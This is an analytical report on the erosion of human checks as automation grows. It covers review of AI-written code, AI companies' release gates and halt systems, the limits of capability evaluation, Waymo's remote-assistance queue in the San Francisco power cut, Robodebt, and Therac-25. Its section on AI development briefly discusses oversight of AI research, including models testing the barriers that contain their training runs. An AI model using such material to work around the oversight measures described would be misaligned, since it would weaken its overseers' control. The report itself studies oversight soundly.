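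Revert rates don't measure this loss. As with the decline in checking skill that Gan and Gan modelled, daily results can stay good for as long as the AI works. Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment suggests that newcomers are the most exposed, since participants who let an AI write their code learned less about finding errors.

Some software projects have rules that keep people involved. The Zig programming language bans all AI-written contributions, a policy that fits its aim of mentoring new contributors, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026). Linux allows AI assistance but requires a person to review the code, take responsibility for it and sign it.

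### What most companies do

Few companies have gone as far as the Claude Code team. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the best data on the typical firm, which come from a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. Chen and Stratton used records from 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the economists could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted the tools.

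*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that after a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers opened 35.7% more pull requests but completed only about 13.7% more planned pieces of work. It found that large gains in writing code shrink at the later, human steps. The time from opening a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Reviewers wrote more comments on each change, and firms moved labour from writing code to reviewing it. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Although 79.1% of the firms had AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

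Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams that receive a large amount of AI code approve it unread, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks review works as a safeguard even under heavy load, and takes the gap between pull requests and finished work as a sign that reviewers are catching faults. The gap could have other causes, such as agents splitting one piece of work into more pull requests or changes waiting in the queue. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay to analyse their engineers' work may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports aren't a count of outages.

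These data show the pressure to remove reviewers more clearly than the harm from removing them. In the economists' simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. People who know the code do 82.8% of reviews, so a firm can't quickly close that gap by hiring new reviewers. It can make changes easier for people to review or let more of them through without human review. Woodruff warns that the two approaches look the same on a manager's dashboard, since approval times fall either way.

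*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. In total, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so many of the organisations that rely on AI review also keep human review.

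The quality of that manual review is doubtful. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Just 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. As Wang and colleagues argue, a human approval in such a company may be weak evidence that a change is safe. But 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and the Claude Code process relies on identifying those changes.

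CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it stood to benefit from results showing overstretched human reviewers. Respondents described their own organisations, and Kerner's article doesn't suggest that anyone checked their answers against actual reviews. Perhaps the most useful finding is that only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users. Most of the rest would struggle to tell whether dropping human review had made their software worse.

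Survey respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review, but an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for human review loses that freedom until their record improves.

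Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses AI review as a first filter. Huxiu reports that the system carried out 131,246 reviews in a month at an average cost of $1.19, or about $156,000 in total. People still make the decisions about design and about effects on other systems, and they can override the AI's objections to a change. At that price, a firm could have AI review every change and still pay people to review the important ones. Firms drop human reviewers mostly to avoid waiting for them.

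### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, some customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's website and shopping app. More than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage-tracking service, and Amazon blamed a software deployment. The Financial Times then reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon had called engineers to a mandatory meeting about a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted changes. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

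Amazon disputed much of this. It told Fortune that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

The two accounts may not fully conflict. A manager could have proposed the rule in an email without the company ever adopting it, and an AI tool can contribute to an outage without writing the faulty code, for instance by giving an engineer bad advice. But what happened is unclear from the public record. Even if the newspaper was right on every point, the case wouldn't show that a lack of human review caused the outages, because nobody has reported what review the faulty changes received.

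Another company seems to have restored a human step. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-generated changes had caused outages and that a new rule required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. This single anonymous account gives no figures on whether outages fell, but it suggests that a software company can restore human sign-off quickly while it still employs senior engineers who know the code.

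### What people still do in AI development

AI companies use their own agents to develop the next models, so a fault missed in review could affect every later system. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, so Claude helped measure the company's dependence on it. The models may be right, but if they misjudge who led a project, the error could grow as they do more of the work.

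Leading a research project, unlike writing its code, involves choosing which question to ask and deciding what a result means. A reviewer can test a finished program, but will find it much harder to notice that a better experiment was never run. If people supervise such work mainly by reading summaries, they may still be able to stop a project but no longer know when they should.

OpenAI has placed its checks at a few large decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Developers must argue in writing, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

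Human review should be easier to sustain at such gates than for code, because a company releases a few models a year but merges thousands of changes a day. Reviewers can spend weeks on one decision. But the model already exists when they review it, and the gate doesn't cover the many smaller choices that shaped it. The halt system is fast, but someone must first notice a reason to use it. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain its training runs, so some of the evidence reviewers rely on comes from AI.

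### Measuring AI without a human baseline

Reviewers at these gates need to know what a model can do, and evaluators have usually measured this by comparing models with people. METR uses a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Testers therefore need skilled people to attempt the tasks, or at least a good estimate of how long people would take.

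METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. METR finds that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing people on tasks that long would mean paying several experts for weeks each, and a newer model might make the result obsolete before they finished.

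On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested. Once they do, comparing them with people no longer shows whether a model is slightly better than an expert or far better. A company that planned to add safeguards when its models reached expert level would know that they had reached it, but not by how much they had exceeded it.

Evaluators can replace the human baseline for some tasks. If the task is to make a program run faster, they can measure the program's speed and compare a new model's result with an older model's. Neither method tests whether people could still have found the model's mistakes. This is even harder to test for tasks without a checkable answer, such as judging whether a research plan is promising, because evaluators then need someone whose judgement they trust more than the model's.

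A different test would be to let agents run a small, contained project alone and compare the result with that of a mixed team of people and agents. A company could use this to estimate how much output a laboratory would lose without its people, which is what Cotra's milestones depend on. It would still need people who could tell which result was better.

The baseline can also disappear because engineers who work with agents every day get less practice working alone. A test of unaided people in 2028 might then measure a weaker group than the same test in 2025, and a model could appear to pull further ahead without having improved. Evaluators can guard against this by recording unaided performance now and keeping some tasks secret for later use, but those records can't cover kinds of work that don't exist yet.

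## Operating records of driverless taxis and their remaining human staff

Companies that run driverless taxis in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check part of their record, whereas software companies choose which of their failures to publish. Waymo, the leading operator and a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Its cars have driven far enough to show whether they crash less often than people do. But the record can't show what would happen without human staff, because Waymo still relies on many people and doesn't publish how often its cars need their help.

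### Who still works around a driverless taxi

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote assistance agent. The agent may check whether the car is empty or clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo described this work in a February 2026 letter, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. Agents don't watch the cars between requests and never steer them, and a car can reject their advice. Agents reply within seconds on average, and the car resolves most requests itself before they answer.

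About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The American staff include a team that responds to collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

Much of the remaining work is physical. Roadside crews and tow trucks fetch cars that can't move. At the depots, mechanics repair the cars, electricians maintain the chargers and other staff prepare the cars for passengers. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker who has to clean human faeces out of the cars.

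Whether a remote agent is in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, depends on what the car does when the agent doesn't answer. The agent's advice is optional if the car carries on, but if the car stops and waits, it effectively needs the agent's approval to continue.

### Crash rates with and without a driver

Waymo's newest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports these rates per million miles:

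| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. About 3 of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent.

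Waymo's figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human rates come from police reports and traffic data for the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

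The comparison has other limits. Waymo did the analysis itself, although the crash data are public and its methods have passed peer review. The analysis doesn't adjust for the time of day. The human crash rates leave out freeways and include drunk and distracted drivers, and no public data allow a comparison with professional taxi drivers. These limits could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to reverse it.

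This comparison is the strongest available evidence that removing a person can improve safety, and regulators have no comparable evidence for airliners with one pilot. But it covers only crashes, so it omits incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance without hitting anything.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

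A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it first asks a human agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed replies. The cars idled while they waited, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

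ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, so some probably stopped more than once, although some accounts describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

The consequences came out at a city hearing in March 2026. According to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, after the mayor called its chief executive,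 and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

The power cut would have caused traffic jams even without driverless taxis. Waymo names the dark signals as the main cause of the gridlock, and the city's rail services also had to cut back. But human drivers don't normally wait at a dark signal for permission from someone in another state or country.

### Why the remote staff could not keep up

Waymo plans its staffing from the mileage it expects and from records of how many requests its cars send from each city at each time of day. This works well when requests have unrelated causes, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked van, because the total across a large fleet stays fairly steady. But a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once.

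In an invented example, 1,000 cars together send an average of 10 requests a minute. An agent needs 30 seconds for each request, so 10 agents can answer 20 a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and cars almost never wait long. A power failure then causes 400 cars to send requests at almost the same moment.

| Arrangement | Requests | Answers per minute | Wait for the last car |
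|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 400 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 10 agents, and stopped cars block 200 others, which also send requests | 600 | 20 | 30 minutes |
| 100 agents | 400 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 10 agents, and cars settle nine in ten cases alone | 40 | 20 | 2 minutes |

To keep the wait to two minutes, the company needs either ten times the staff, most of them idle on ordinary days, or a tenth of the requests. It could also withdraw cars before the queue grows. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, told Senator Markey that when its agents are overloaded, it makes fewer taxis available or brings in more staff.

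The second row reflects a problem that the law scholar Smith raised in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Pictures from that night show Waymo cars blocking one another. Agents who handle each car separately may respond to a car that can't move until another car does. Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone would.

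When every car has a driver, no car has to queue for help, because each driver decides alone. A car starts to depend on shared staff as soon as its driver is removed, so this is a threshold problem even though people are still involved. The harm to the city grows gradually with the size of the fleet, since ten stalled cars are a nuisance but several hundred can close streets to fire engines.

### What more decisive cars gain and give up

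Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. Waymo's response matches the change from the first row to the last in the example. The cars would also keep moving if the power cut disabled the mobile network, which some experts at first suspected had happened in San Francisco.

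In return, Waymo gives up a second opinion in some of the cases where its software is least sure. The value of that opinion depends on how often an agent's answer changes what the car does, which outsiders can't find out. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often agents intervene. The loss may be small if cars resolve most requests unaided, as Waymo says, but the requests they don't resolve are probably the difficult ones.

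The agents also make mistakes. The same Senate report describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an agent. The car was supposed to be able to reject unsafe advice, but it didn't in this case.

More decisive cars could also all make the same mistake, as copies of one AI model can. If Waymo's software misreads a police officer's gestures at a dark junction, many of its cars may misread them. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. Nothing suggests that the update after the power cut caused this problem. But police also directed traffic by hand on the night of the power cut, so a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way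 stop will sometimes be wrong.

### Criticism and Waymo's replies

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to be at fault, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo replied that it had coordinated closely with city officials throughout. The mayor's account fits Koopman's criticism better than Waymo's reply, because the mayor said he had called the company after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

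Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, and says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should require proof that the company could handle one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This fits the queue example, since a fleet of 20 cars can't produce 400 requests.

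Cummings rejected the idea that the event was too unusual to plan for, because California often loses power. Waymo called the scale of the disruption extraordinary. Both can be true, since Waymo's cars had handled smaller power cuts under the same rules.

Smith questions whether a car is fully driverless if it stops to wait for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, and suggests that it belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale. A level 3 car may need a person to take over, while a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Waymo says that its cars stay in control while they wait and can find a place to park if they lose contact with the agents. This reply addresses lost connections better than it addresses long waits for an agent when the connection is working.

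At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It denied that having agents in the Philippines had made any difference. It didn't commit to linking its software to the city's alerts about areas to avoid. It also wouldn't say how many staff it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic, and without those figures the city can't judge whether the same queue would form again.

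### Incidents and rules in 2026

Waymo's cars have continued to get stuck. On 1 March, one blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Over the Fourth of July holiday, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets and Waymo paused its San Francisco service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*). Like the power cut, a flood affects many cars at once.

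A company can have a very good average record and still repeat one kind of mistake. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after three of them entered the same closed construction zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction zone and that no cars collided. The state had restricted freeway driving in May after similar incidents, and found that the company's corrections hadn't worked. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

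New state rules address part of the problem. Since July 2026, California has required operators to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. That should prevent another 53-minute wait on hold, but it doesn't shorten the queue of requests from cars. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

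No federal standards cover remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill covering where agents work, their qualifications, what companies must report and message transmission delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Waymo says its typical transmission delay is a quarter of a second or less, but cars in San Francisco waited for minutes. A limit on transmission delay would therefore not have prevented the jams, although a rule on emergency staffing might have.

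### What a driver did besides driving

A taxi driver also does many small jobs that passengers and cities rarely think about. Removing the driver divides them among several groups.

| Task | Who does it now | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking on a passenger who doesn't respond | Remote staff, then emergency services | Nobody in the car can wake the passenger |
| Carrying luggage or helping someone to the door | Nobody from the company | The passenger needs a companion or a stranger |
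| Obeying police gestures | The car's software | Waymo had to recall its cars over this |
| Moving a broken car | Roadside crews, tow trucks, sometimes firefighters | Help takes time to arrive |
| Talking to police after a crash | Remote response team | The phone line can be overloaded |
| Cleaning and charging | Depot staff | The car must reach the depot |
| Reporting a fire or an injured pedestrian | Possibly nobody | Agents don't watch the road continuously |

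Some of this work has moved to public employees. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. A driver would have turned round and spoken to him. San Francisco officials complained that their crews had become "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agreed at a hearing that it relied on them too much. Waymo's crash statistics do not include the time crews lose to this work.

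Reporting hazards is the easiest task to overlook, because it was never part of the service passengers paid for. A remote agent would normally see smoke coming from a house only if the car happened to send a request at that moment. Waymo could program its cars to recognise and report smoke and other hazards, but only those its engineers had thought of.

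## Public inquiries into removed human steps and laws that require a human signature

Taxi drivers weren't hired to report fires, so nobody counted that work before removing the drivers. When the loss of a human step leads to serious harm or a public dispute, an inquiry may reconstruct what the person had been doing. Inquiries can obtain internal documents and question witnesses, which researchers can rarely do. But governments usually set up inquiries after something has gone wrong, so the findings can't show how often organisations remove people without trouble.

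Two public inquiries and one independent investigation examined an Australian welfare scheme, Canadian lighthouses and a radiation machine from the 1980s. None of the three cases involved modern AI.

### How Robodebt removed the officer's check

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the government, and employers report pay to the tax office. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the two and picked out about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient. If the figures still didn't match, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay information. The department raised debts only after these checks.

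The Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, removed the officer from most cases. Software spread the employer's income figure evenly over the period worked, often a whole year, and asked the recipient to explain any discrepancy online. If the recipient didn't reply, or only confirmed the total, the software calculated a debt from the average and could add a 10% penalty. These details come from the report of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), whose overview appears in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

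In an invented example, someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the next 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. This person earned nothing while on the benefit, so owes nothing. But the software averages the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 in each. It calculates that each payment should have been $450 lower and raises a debt of $5,850, plus a penalty of $585. An officer who asked the employer for the dates of employment would have found the mistake.

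The department went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate.

Recipients now had to do the checking. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months. To save money, the department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the pilots, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, 76% of those in the online scheme had debts based on averages.

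The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) reported that a government minister put the number of victims at 433,000. The Royal Commission described people driven to despair by demands for payment.

Some staff saw the errors early. In 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about the use of averaged income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people and retired in 2017 after her warnings went unheeded, The Canberra Times reports. Taylor had the knowledge a good checker needs, but she couldn't have stopped the scheme even by refusing to accept it, because the software could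 raise debts without her.

### The missing check and the unlawful rule

The missing check explains only part of the harm. People chose the averaging rule, and the software applied it as they intended. In 2014, the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Also in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging.

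Some of this concealment was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official watchdog, in 2017. It cleared the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

Keeping the officers wouldn't have been enough if they had followed the same rule. In a manual version of the programme in 2015, staff handled the cases but still used tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. A fully automated system with a lawful rule could have closed every case in which it had no fortnightly pay data, which would have missed some real overpayments without inventing any.

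Under the old procedure, officers obtained the pay information that could show a debt was wrong, and the time this took limited how many cases they could handle. Even if every officer had applied the unlawful rule, 20,000 cases a year would have harmed far fewer people than 20,000 a week. Both protections largely disappeared when the online system replaced the officers' investigations, so this was a threshold problem even though many people still worked on the scheme. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, but their work didn't restore the check that officers had provided.

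### Lighthouse keepers and the work outside their job

Canada's lighthouse keepers were a different case, because machines could already do much of their official job. The number of staffed stations fell from 264 in 1970 to 50 in 2009. Those 50 were in British Columbia and in Newfoundland and Labrador, and the Canadian Coast Guard planned to remove their keepers too. After protests, the fisheries minister asked the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans whether the keepers' "additional services" were necessary. The committee's report, *Seeing the Light* (2010), sets out the arguments on both sides.

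At 32 of the 50 stations, the light could already work without a keeper. The Coast Guard's figures for 2006 to 2009 show how much of the time major lights were working:

| Region | Lights with keepers | Lights without keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Pacific | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The Coast Guard wanted to spend the money on search and rescue and other services instead. Staffed stations in the two regions cost C$11.2 million in 2008–09, or about C$224,000 each. Most developed countries had removed their keepers, and the Coast Guard knew of no evidence that this had made the sea more dangerous.

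Supporters of the keepers replied that the figures include only outages that someone noticed. A light that fails on a remote coast stays on record as working until a passing sailor reports it.

Much of the dispute was about work other than tending the light. Keepers on the Pacific coast reported the weather every three hours during the day, and sent special warnings when it changed suddenly. Their reports included the state of the sea, which automated stations on land didn't measure. Weather buoys worked only about 90% of the time and typically failed in storms. Keepers also listened to the distress channel day and night. A keeper near Victoria reported that a boat's wake had capsized 12 kayakers. In October 2010, keepers in Newfoundland pulled a boat ashore in a storm and sheltered a man and his mother for five days.

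It is less clear that this work justified the cost. The national weather service called the keepers' reports useful but not essential, since its automated stations reported every hour, day and night. The Coast Guard said its rescue system didn't rely on keepers, who had no search and rescue training. The people the committee met overwhelmingly wanted the keepers to stay. But stories of rescues can't show how many of those rescued would have died without a keeper. Comparing deaths at sea off Nova Scotia before and after 1993, when it lost its last keepers, would give better evidence.

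The committee recommended halting the plan and deciding station by station, after a full study of costs and benefits. The ministry then dropped the plan, according to the Nanaimo Bulletin.

Coastal communities feared losing the keepers' rescue and weather work, which would happen only when a station lost its last keeper. Automating the lamp and the foghorn changed little while a keeper still lived there. On long stretches of the British Columbia coast there was no one else to do this work, so removing the keeper would have ended it at once. The Coast Guard regarded the work as outside its core mandate. An organisation that considers only whether a machine can do the official job may leave such work out of its decision.

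### Therac-25 operators and the "proceed" key

A person can also stay at the controls yet provide almost no protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official inquiry followed. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, and they warn that their account may omit some factors.

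When the machine detected a fault, it either shut down until someone reset it or paused. After a pause, the operator could press "P" for "proceed" up to five times before the machine required a reset. *The Operator Interface*, a section of the same article, explains why operators pressed it so readily. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

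At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a patient's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", which was standard practice, and the machine stopped again. After the fifth pause it shut down. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients with the machine that day. The first patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, at least 65 times a typical dose.

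The operator was in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because treatment could not resume without the keypress. But the operator couldn't tell a dangerous pause from a harmless one, and the screen indicated that the patient had received nothing. A more cautious operator might have called the technician sooner, but the technician didn't find the fault either.

Hardware had protected patients better than the operators did. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had related software problems but injured nobody, because separate devices blocked unsafe settings. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software for many of these checks. After the Hamilton accident, a Canadian regulator asked the company to make the machine shut down completely after a dose-rate malfunction, which would have removed the option to press "P". The company instead reduced the retries allowed from five to three. More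 overdoses followed before it added hardware safeguards.

The operators gradually became less attentive, because each harmless pause made the next one easier to ignore. The new design removed the hardware checks all at once. An independent machine can evidently protect patients better than a person who relies on the faulty machine for information.

### What a signature adds in law

Pressing "P" didn't commit the operator to saying that the treatment was safe. Laws that require a signature go further by designating a person who can stop the process by not signing.

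A signature can also oblige the signer to have grounds for what they certify. When someone certifies that a product meets its specification, a court or regulator can later ask what those grounds were. If Australian law had required an official to certify a person's actual income in each fortnight before raising a debt, the official would have had no evidence for the certificate in many Robodebt cases. A careless official could still have signed, but the missing evidence would have been easier to see.

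The law can also hold the signer liable. Someone who could lose a professional licence has a reason to check carefully, and can cite that risk to a manager who wants the work approved today. An AI system has no licence or savings to lose, so it can't take over this function even if it finds more faults than a chemist does. Personal responsibility for each decision therefore ends when the last signer is removed, which makes this a threshold problem, although signers may have stopped checking carefully long before.

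Signatures protect only against problems the signer can see. In February 2015, Australia's social services minister signed a brief on the proposal that became Robodebt. The brief noted that the law would have to change, and the minister agreed that officials should work on that change. The later Cabinet proposal said no new law was necessary, so ministers who read only that document had no warning of the legal problem.

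### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known law on human oversight of AI, but it requires few signatures. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess welfare claims or control the safety of certain products.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the text on the European Commission's website, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, they must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

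Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

These duties address problems seen in some of the older failures. The Therac-25's unexplained error numbers left operators unable to understand the machine, which Article 14 is meant to prevent. Colleen Taylor understood Robodebt's errors but lacked the authority that Article 26 requires overseers to have. However, the Act might not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

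Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. It can be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to stop it. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

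The duty on automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. A provider can print a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour. Awareness may not help much either, given the earlier finding that training and instructions had not prevented the bias.

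These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can tell from experience whether they work. Under the original Act, they would have covered most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and welfare. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

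### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

EU medicines law goes further by requiring an individual to sign. A manufacturer can't release a batch of medicine for sale until a *Qualified Person* certifies that its production and testing complied with the law and the product's authorisation. This person normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology and at least two years of relevant experience. The manufacturer must always have a Qualified Person available, and national authorities can suspend one who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

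Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice allows the Qualified Person to rely on other people's work instead of repeating every test, but they must make sure that this reliance is well founded. So one signature may cover the work of many people and machines.

Manufacturers have already automated some of the checks that come before the signature. With approval, they can release a batch based on measurements taken during production instead of tests on the finished medicine, but a Qualified Person still has to certify it. Under the EU's 2011 rules on computerised systems, which are broad enough to include AI, release software should let only Qualified Persons certify a batch and should record who did so.

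In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex on AI in medicine manufacturing. For tasks that directly affect patient safety or product quality, it would allow only models that don't learn during use and that always give the same output for the same input. It would rule out generative AI, such as chatbots, for those tasks. A model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer would need to measure how well its staff do the job before replacing them.

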